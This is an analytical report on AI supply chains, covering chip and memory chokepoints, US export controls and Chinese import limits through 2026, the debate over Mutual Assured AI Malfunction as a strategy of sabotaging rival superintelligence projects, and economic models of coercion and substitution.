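# Sabotage, Substitution and Chokepoints in AI Supply Chains

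## What AI systems are built from and how a rival could interfere

An AI supply chain is everything a developer needs to train and run a model: data, software, chips, chipmaking machines, data centres and electricity. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, and each depends on the other, or on the other's allies, for parts of this chain. Either could therefore try to slow its rival by interfering with supplies. The United States has done so openly since October 2022, through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Strategists also discuss harsher and more secretive methods, such as spoiling training data, tampering with hardware or attacking data centres. Any of these measures might decide the competition, or the target might recover, buy elsewhere and carry on at a higher price.

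In a lecture covered by Regan (2026) in *Chips and Chokepoints*, the historian Chris Miller said that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip on its own. The United States has the largest share of the industry but still relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical steps. Miller noted that China's share is surprisingly small for a country that manufactures so much else.

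### From text and silicon to a running model

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, from text. They gather trillions of words from the public web, buy licences to books and news archives, and pay programmers, doctors and other specialists to write problems and good answers. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers use the smaller sets of expert-written problems and answers to train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The result is a file of weights, which a company copies onto many servers to run the model for its customers.

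Nobody controls the supply of web text, so a rival would struggle to withhold it. Spoiling it looks easier, since anyone can publish a web page. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief on AI, lists both concerns: that models will stop improving without fresh, good data, and that adversaries will inject their own material.

At several stages of hardware production, only a few firms can do the work. The first stage is chip design. Nvidia is the leading seller of AI chips, and AMD, Google and Amazon also design their own. All four use specialised design software from firms such as Cadence and Synopsys, and none owns a factory that makes its AI chips.

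The factories need lithography machines, which project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. Other tools deposit, etch and inspect the layers. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, names Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States for processing, KLA of the United States for inspection, and Tokyo Electron of Japan among the equipment makers. It also names Cymer, an American maker of the light sources inside lithography machines. ASML therefore needs American parts even though it dominates its own market, so one chokepoint can depend on another.

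Fabrication is the most familiar chokepoint. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had 5.4%, according to the same data in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). These figures cover all contract chips, including cheap parts for household electronics. TSMC's position is even stronger in advanced chips, including those used for AI.

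A processor also needs data delivered fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with memory chips stacked on top of one another. Three companies supply nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) put SK hynix at 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (the figures are rounded). Samsung may since have taken the lead. 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Both companies are South Korean, which matters more to a state thinking about supply than which of them is ahead.

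Packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit, with connections far denser than a circuit board allows. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that memory made up 63% of component spending on chips by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in late 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. It put packaging at 15%, the processor at 13% and everything else at about 10%. Although the processor is a small share of the spending, the other components are useless without it.

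Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell build the finished chips into servers, often eight to a machine, and cloud companies install thousands of these servers in data centres. The largest sites draw around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Land, cooling equipment, transformers and power stations take time to arrange, but many firms in many countries supply them. A rival could not control that supply, so to interfere at this stage it would have to damage a particular site or grid.

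### Denial and contamination

Denial means openly withholding or destroying an input, for example through an export ban or a missile strike on a data centre. Contamination means secretly making data or hardware faulty while it still appears usable, for example by planting misleading documents in a training set or altering a chip so that it sometimes miscalculates.

Forms of interference differ in timing. A target that is denied supplies knows at once, and often beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that American rules take time to draft and that temporary licences can keep sales going after a rule takes effect, which gives Chinese firms a chance to stockpile. A 2020 Chinese antitrust settlement may help them, since it requires Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

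Contamination does its damage through the target's own continued work, as engineers train on the bad data, build the next model on the last one, and buy more of the faulty part. Once somebody notices, the target can discard the input, go back to a copy of the model saved before the contamination, and test later deliveries more carefully. From then on, the target has only lost some supplies and time, as it would have if the attacker had destroyed the supplies, and the attacker has probably lost its way in. The attacker also faces a trade-off, because serious damage shows up in tests and damage slight enough to escape them may not matter.

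Suspicion of equipment can persist after a fault is fixed, or arise when there was no fault. In July 2025 China's internet regulator raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Chinese authorities urged firms to avoid it. Nobody had publicly shown that the chip was compromised, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that the complaint may have been partly a bargaining tool. An attacker who persuades a rival to distrust sound equipment has achieved a form of denial with very little effort. Miller told the Carnegie Mellon audience that trust will replace access as the main worry about semiconductors.

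### Substitutes and informal channels

Substitution means making up for a lost input by switching suppliers or materials, redesigning the product, or using more of something else. For example, after the US government restricted Nvidia's A100 chip in October 2022, the company slowed the links through which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. The A800 was worse for large training runs, but it was legal to sell there. How much a cut-off hurts depends largely on what Miller calls supply elasticity. A rival can do little damage by cutting off a good that has several sources or whose makers can quickly expand production.

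An informal supply channel is a way around the restriction itself. Some channels, such as smuggling, are illegal, while others breach a provider's terms or are lawful. Chinese companies have, for example, rented American chips in foreign data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells Chinese customers computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. (American prosecutors are separately investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which would be plainly illegal.) Export rules had governed where chips went, and supporters of tighter rules complained that they did not cover a user logging in from Beijing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats the Commerce Department's later claims about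 the legal status of such past arrangements as contestable.

By the end of October 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips sold for more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person quoted in the Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

### When interference would be decisive

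Interference is decisive if it denies a rival a capability for long enough to change the outcome of the competition. Raising the rival's costs alone is not enough. Whether an act is decisive depends on how much the target loses, how soon it notices, how long it takes to recover, and whether a delay of that length matters.

In a hypothetical example, a training run needs 90 days on 100,000 chips. If an attack destroys 30,000 of them at the start and no replacements arrive, the run takes about 129 days, a delay of 39 days. If the attacker instead corrupts the training data, the loss depends mostly on how long the corruption goes unnoticed. If engineers find it on day 10, they lose at most ten days plus the time it takes to clean the data. If they find it on day 80, they may lose 80 days. Saved copies of the model would reduce the loss whether they find the corruption early or late.

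The effect of a lasting embargo has to be calculated differently, because the embargo limits how fast a country adds compute, the processing power used to train and run models. If compute at the frontier triples every year, a country held to a third of the compute it would otherwise have had is a year behind where it would have been. This estimate favours the side imposing the embargo, because it assumes the country makes no better use of each chip.

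How much a delay matters depends on what the competition is for. Asked what winning would mean for the United States, Miller mentioned spreading AI quickly through the economy, raising productivity, keeping American firms ahead, and adopting AI for defence faster than others. A country can lose several months on one model and still do well at all of these. But if the first state to reach some capability could lock in its advantage, the same delay might decide who wins.

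This helps explain why informed people disagree about the effect of the controls. Miller suggested that without them China might already lead the world in AI. Brackett concludes that they have slowed China's ambitions without crippling them, and cites smuggling, domestic alternatives and the growth of firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and the success of these firms doesn't show how much further they would have got with unlimited chips. Both Miller and Brackett may be right, in which case the controls set China back but were not decisive.

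### American controls and Chinese import limits since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls in October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by releasing slower versions of its chips, and BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023 to cover them. Nvidia then announced the H20, which fell below the new thresholds.

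On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM and to more chipmaking tools, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes. BIS also added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to its restricted list. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

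The administration halted H20 exports to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August BIS approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases, and in September they effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

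In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the considerably more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, but in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had so far been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

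The obstacle was now largely in Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly told leading companies that summer that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. Analysts in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a temporary measure to ease a shortage of training capacity and thought China still aimed for self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by August. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

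In early November two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. American export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips needed Beijing's permission. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the third quarter. That would be only $4,000 a chip, while server prices a year earlier imply something closer to $35,000, so either the stockpile is smaller than reported or much of it does not appear in that revenue. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the export rules permit, at a total list price above $35 billion.

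Nvidia disclosed on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A new BIS rule aimed at rented computing took effect two days later. Exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a frontier training cluster. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned operators. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve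 Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

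## The strategic argument that sabotage could stop a rival

Some strategists believe that sabotage, or the threat of it, could keep a rival from ever completing the most powerful AI systems. The best-known case for this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argue that no great power will let a rival alone build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), and that each will threaten to sabotage any project that seems likely to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

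### Why a state would attack, and how

A rival that kept control of a superintelligence could use it to build weapons nobody else had. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, mentions missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but its main concern is how fast such a state could invent new weapons, rather than any one of them. The state might even find a way round its opponents' nuclear deterrent. Opponents could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. A rival that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everyone, including its own allies.

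The argument also depends on the lead growing quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A country that is a few months ahead when a recursion begins could be much further ahead when it ends, because AI would advance much more each month.

A worried state would start with espionage, to learn what the rival was building and where. It could then turn to covert contamination, for example by recruiting insiders to alter training data or by hacking a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could move to open denial, first attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply through computer networks and then firing missiles at the building. Finally, it could threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. *Crucial considerations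 in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, adds killing leading researchers and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks an attack becomes much less likely as the methods become more severe.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a developer could shield a large project from sabotage. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have lax security. They say the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down while its competitors carried on.

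Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM states would act before a superintelligence exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They do not expect it to stay stable on its own. States would have to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres away from cities, prepare cyberattacks in advance, and let rivals check what they were doing, which in effect means agreeing to leave their most valuable projects open to attack.

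### Putting a number on it

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduced the argument to three premises and said how likely he thought each was to be true. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States leads and China attacks. He noted that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia might have more reason to attack than China because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

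1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). By this he means that the Communist Party falls or that China ceases to be a great power.
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.252, or roughly 25%. Delaney gives this as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI development by at least six months, and perhaps by much more.

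| Change to the premises | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Premise 1 falls to 30% | 11% |
| Premise 1 rises to 90% | 32% |
| Premise 2 or premise 3 falls to 30% | 13% |
| Premise 2 or premise 3 rises to 90% | 38% |
| All three fall by 10 points | 15% |
| All three rise by 10 points | 39% |

Small disagreements about the premises add up. Someone who rates each premise ten percentage points lower than Delaney does reaches an overall estimate of 15%, while someone who rates each ten points higher reaches 39%.

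The 25% also doesn't quite match its description. Delaney put the six-month delay into his second premise, so the first two premises give a 42% chance of such a delay. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives up the race. His definition leaves out the case where the United States expects sabotage and never races. That would be MAIM at its most successful, but the second premise would be false because no attack took place.

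Delaney multiplied the figures on the assumption that the premises are largely independent. He did not need this assumption, because each credence already takes the earlier premises as given, so the product is correct however the premises are related. The product could be wrong, however, if the last 60% is really a general estimate of American resolve. Delaney himself pointed out that China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to give way, so the cases in which China attacks are not typical.

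Suppose the United States would back down in 60% of cases. China can partly predict which cases these are, and attacks in 80% of them and 30% of the others. China still attacks in 60% of cases overall (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), but an attack and an American retreat occur together in 48% of cases, compared with 36% if the two were independent. This raises the final result from 25% to about 34%. The two could also be negatively related, because as the United States came closer to superintelligence, China would have more reason to attack and the United States more reason to press on. If both figures stay at 60% and nothing is known about how they are related, the result could be anything from 14% to 42%.

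### How much power the leader would gain

The first premise is about what China believes, and critics doubt that the belief would be correct. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observed that from 2022 to 2025 the United States kept a lead of only about six months while capabilities advanced at a manageable pace. China could probably also steal a finished model, since a model is a file, and it could protect enough of its nuclear forces to retaliate whatever the Americans had built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon likewise thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find every submarine or stop every missile.

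In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues against the idea of a single leap. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Many of its benefits would take years to appear because people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. On this view, there would be no particular month in which one country could impose its will on the rest.

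Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months today is weak evidence of how large the gap would be after a recursion. Most frontier AI companies are planning for AI that does AI research, and a state cannot base its security on the hope that they are wrong. This is a fair answer to Wildeford and Delaney's point about the recent past, but a weaker one to Mazarr, since even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for factories and field trials.

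Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. But Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, which counts against the premise for now. They regard the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Their view could change quickly if recursive self-improvement visibly began.

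### Knowing when to strike

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence still has to know when the rival is close to building it. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the things spies can most easily count, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable guides to a rival's progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much and are far harder to see. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having trained it for much less than American developers spent, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

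Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, and set off an unnecessary attack. In another, they miss a new model design and do nothing. Each side would also have reasons to understate its progress, and spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it.

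It is also hard to decide how much progress is too much. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious occasion to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without people. Disruption is then clearly warranted, they say, and most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence. AI Frontiers raises the possibility of a much faster takeoff, in days or even minutes, which would leave nobody time to respond.

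Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a blackout is a public event, and the United States could decide how to respond after it happened. Under MAIM, a state has to act beforehand, based on its own estimate of a rival's research progress.

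In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared what they called a hair-trigger balance, with each side watching the other with something close to paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they argue at least offers inspections and agreed steps to contain it. They are right that a frightened state might attack whether or not anyone had a doctrine for it. But a policy of striking early gives the other side a reason to hide its work or strike first, and some of the inspection technology that is supposed to prevent this does not exist yet.

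### Whether an attack would work, and whether the threat would deter

Mazarr, restating the RAND critique, says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the victim could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training run elsewhere, and might in time spread the work over many sites. The attacker would also risk nuclear retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative.

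An attacker that could strike a chokepoint might not need to hit hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and Khoja's remark about chip supply is therefore important to their case, but their essay gives little evidence for it. If a state could stop a rival's supply of advanced chips for years, it could hold back every new data centre at once, though the chips already installed would keep working. If the rival could find other suppliers within months, the attacker would again have to target individual data centres.

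Rehman and colleagues argued that even if an attack would work, the threat might not deter anyone. A state that halts its programme loses much the same as it would from sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also found that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence. Its author, David Abecassis, doubted that sabotage would harm a determined rival enough to stop it racing.

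Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and stopping at 0, and its rival has an 80% chance of destroying the project. Carrying on is then worth 20, minus any harm the attack does beyond destroying the project. If the rival only ruins a training run quietly, that further harm is small and the state carries on. To deter the state, the rival has to threaten further harm greater than 20. Quiet sabotage is therefore the most believable threat but the least likely to deter, and the rival may not dare to carry out a threat severe enough to work.

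Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that keeps racing must spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and threats tied to especially dangerous methods may steer it towards safer ones. They also hope that mutual vulnerability will lead to an agreement. That would change the calculation in the example, because stopping would have some value if the rival stopped too. Delaney similarly says that China would probably have to limit its own programme, since the United States would be unlikely to submit to sabotage from a country that was still racing.

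The claim that sabotage could slow a rival and help bring about a treaty is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that it could stop the rival.

### What covert operations can deliver

This argument depends heavily on covert tampering, since it is the least likely kind of attack to start a war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are open to carefully designed deterrence but warn that if covert sabotage became infeasible, MAIM would rest on threats of missile strikes alone and be dangerously unstable.

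*The Subversive Trilemma*, by Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, gives reasons to expect less from such operations than their advocates do. Maschmeyer distinguishes three things an attacker wants: speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting an operation to its first effects. Intensity covers both how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control means control over the system and what happens to it. Improving one of the three tends to make the others worse.

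The trade-off comes from working secretly inside somebody else's system. The attacker needs time to learn how the system works, find a weakness and avoid discovery. If it hurries, it understands less and is more likely to fail or cause unintended effects. If it aims for greater damage, there are more ways for it to be noticed. Once the victim notices, it can revoke passwords, remove the malicious software and repair the weakness, as Maschmeyer explained in Lawfare, a national-security publication.

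Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, using interviews, leaked documents and technical reports. He chose a conflict in which the constraints should have been least severe, because a leading cyber power had years to work against a much weaker opponent. He still found that the operations brought Russia little strategic benefit. Five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and none was an attempt to spoil an AI model.

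Nonetheless, the theory applies closely to MAIM and casts doubt on it. A state alarmed by a rival's recursion would want a large effect within months, on an unfamiliar and closely guarded system, without doing wider damage that might start a war. Maschmeyer (2022) concluded that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. He was replying to Healey (2022), who thought that judging cyber operations to be of limited use ignored several key factors. A state might avoid the problem by breaking into a laboratory's systems years before a crisis, so that the slowest work was already done, although the laboratory might replace its software or discover the intrusion in the meantime.

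Some of the slowness may not be inherent. An article in War on the Rocks attributes delays at US Cyber Command to an organisation built for patient intelligence work, where operations take weeks or months even though the technology does not require it. AI may also make hacking faster. But as Rendall and colleagues note, it could improve defences too, and the country with the project most worth sabotaging would presumably have the better AI.

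### Whether a state may lawfully spoil a rival's data

The law restricts data poisoning less than open attack. In *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute summary of their 2024 book chapter, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully poison the data China uses to develop AI. The United Nations Charter forbids force except with the other state's consent, with Security Council authority, or in self-defence against an armed attack. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force, so the ban probably would not apply.

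A separate rule forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. An act breaks this rule if it is coercive and concerns a matter the other state is entitled to decide for itself. Poisoning data to dictate China's choices could be unlawful whether the data belong to a company or a government, because the purpose is what counts. Corn and Jensen find no rule against cyber sabotage that falls short of intervention, just as there is none against espionage. They say they are not recommending sabotage.

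Their reasoning is hard to reconcile with MAIM. Quietly making a model worse might escape the rule against intervention, but under MAIM a state uses sabotage to make a rival give up a project, which looks much more like coercion. They also consider it extremely unlikely that Chinese AI research could count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond to it in self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja contend that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and expect attitudes to change as states grasp the danger. If governments accepted that view, it would mainly help to justify missile strikes, which need legal justification far more than data poisoning does.

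### Surviving a rival's lead

Other strategists would rather make sabotage pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival, whoever builds it first, of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Karl Mueller was also one of the RAND critics of MAIM. The strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they change, without aiming to win the race or slow it. Frelinger and Mueller took inspiration from the Cold War, when developments in strategy stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

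Mazarr's version adds a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, while investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), suggests that a resilient country could lose the early stage of the race and still pull ahead later.

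These proposals conflict directly with MAIM, because a rival cannot credibly threaten a data centre that would survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also believe a race between heavily protected, secretive projects would invite panic. Riding out a rival's lead works only if the lead is survivable. It probably is if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, and a state can then accept being second. But if a recursion gave one country an overwhelming military advantage within a year, stronger power grids and spare data centres would not protect the other. The same disagreement over how fast capabilities would grow therefore divides people who want to sabotage a rival from those who want to outlast one.

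### A model without numbers

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) begins to model this competition. The model is a diagram of the causes that raise or lower a country's AI sovereignty, the extent to which it controls its own AI. Chips, electricity and water determine how much compute a country can run, while data and skilled workers help determine what models it can develop. When one of these runs short, the country invests in more, but new capacity arrives after a delay. The delay differs by input, so a country may have chips it cannot run until new power stations are built.

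Clancy and Naugle then add an adversary that tries to reduce the same inputs by means such as physical attack, cyber operations and economic pressure. The model is symmetrical, so each country can invest in its own capacity and degrade its rival's. This suggests that an attacker should look for the input that takes longest to replace, even if it is not the most expensive or advanced. Clancy and Naugle concluded from Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 that such attacks were no longer hypothetical.

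The model is qualitative. It shows the direction of each cause's effect, but it cannot estimate how many months a country would lose from a given attack. Clancy and Naugle plan a numerical simulation. For now, they leave out poisoned training data and compromised chip supplies, so their diagram covers denial much better than contamination. They also leave out advances in lithography and more efficient ways to train models, which might let a victim recover.

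### What reasoning about motives leaves open

Reasoning about incentives can show when a state would want to attack. It can also expose plans that defeat themselves, such as a threat that would hurt the target no more than giving in would, but it cannot show how much damage an attack would do. Delaney's second premise combines the questions of motive and damage, because it is true only if China attacks and the attack delays the United States by at least six months. His 60% might, for example, represent a 75% chance that China tries and an 80% chance that a serious attempt succeeds. If tests and past cases suggested that such attempts succeed only 40% of the time, the premise's probability would fall to 30% and his final estimate to about 13%, even if the chance that China tries stayed at 75%.

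## Economic models of chokepoints and substitution

Delaney's estimate depends partly on how much damage an attempt to cut off supplies would do. Economists have long studied a version of this question by modeling how much output falls when an input becomes scarce. These models cover denial but are of little use for studying contamination, because they measure how much of an input a country has and assume that its quality is sound.

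### Power from a position in a network

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the subject its usual name in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Banks, telephone companies and manufacturers tend to connect through whichever hub already has the most connections, because it is the most useful one to join, so over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

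The state also needs laws and agencies capable of using the hub, and influence over the hub itself. ASML and TSMC are foreign companies, but their reliance on American parts and software gives the United States influence over both. The country that hosts a chokepoint therefore does not always decide how to use it. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) note in *Technological Chokepoints*, a report for the Tony Blair Institute, that American security policy has at times shaped Dutch decisions about selling lithography machines.

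Excluding companies from a supply chain can also make them harder to watch. A Chinese developer that rents American chips in Malaysia leaves records with the company that runs the data centre. If export rules push that developer to use Chinese chips at home, the United States can no longer follow its work through those records.

### Why the last few per cent of a market matter most

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model how a dominant country, the hegemon, can extract concessions from a customer by threatening to stop trading with it. The customer will refuse any demand that would leave it worse off than being cut off, so the hegemon's power depends on how good the customer's other options are.

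That power rises very unevenly with market share. Suppose a buyer spends a share s of its budget for some input on the hegemon's goods. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one supplier's goods replace another's, and suppose it is above 1. If the hegemon stops selling and the other suppliers keep their prices, the buyer's cost for the same useful quantity is multiplied by

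(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

With an elasticity of 3, this gives:

| Hegemon's share | Cost after a cut-off, as a multiple of the old cost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 10 |

A buyer that does 99% of its spending with one supplier can more than halve the damage from a cut-off by moving only 4% of its spending elsewhere. Clayton and colleagues therefore estimate that countries could gain a good deal of security with little loss of trade by diversifying in the few sectors that one power almost controls. They find that American power rests mainly on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing.

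The same reasoning applies to what American chipmakers buy from China. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), just over 5% of their equipment and materials come from China, but China holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. In the model, the rare earth share is much more worrying. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) proposes approving second suppliers in advance and keeping reserves of strategic minerals, which are the kinds of remedies the model supports.

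The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone at the old price. Makers of advanced chips could not do so for years, so the formula understates the early damage from losing Taiwan. The result also depends on how one defines the market. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) reports that Taiwan has 18% of world chip production but 92% of capacity for the most complex logic chips. It also cites an estimate by Lin Jones and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission that a major disruption would raise American logic-chip prices by 59%. Such an average can hide a near-total loss of the chips that AI developers need.

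Customers who expect coercion look for alternatives beforehand, even expensive ones. In Clayton and colleagues' model, each country does this to protect itself, but together they lose some of the benefits of large-scale production. The hegemon loses future leverage, so it has a reason to limit its demands. A single company such as ASML faces a similar problem because it has very few customers for its most advanced machines. Sim and colleagues think that cutting off a key market could, in the extreme, bring the company down. They also say American export controls are part of why China has worked harder to make its own chips, and they advise governments to keep such leverage mainly as a deterrent.

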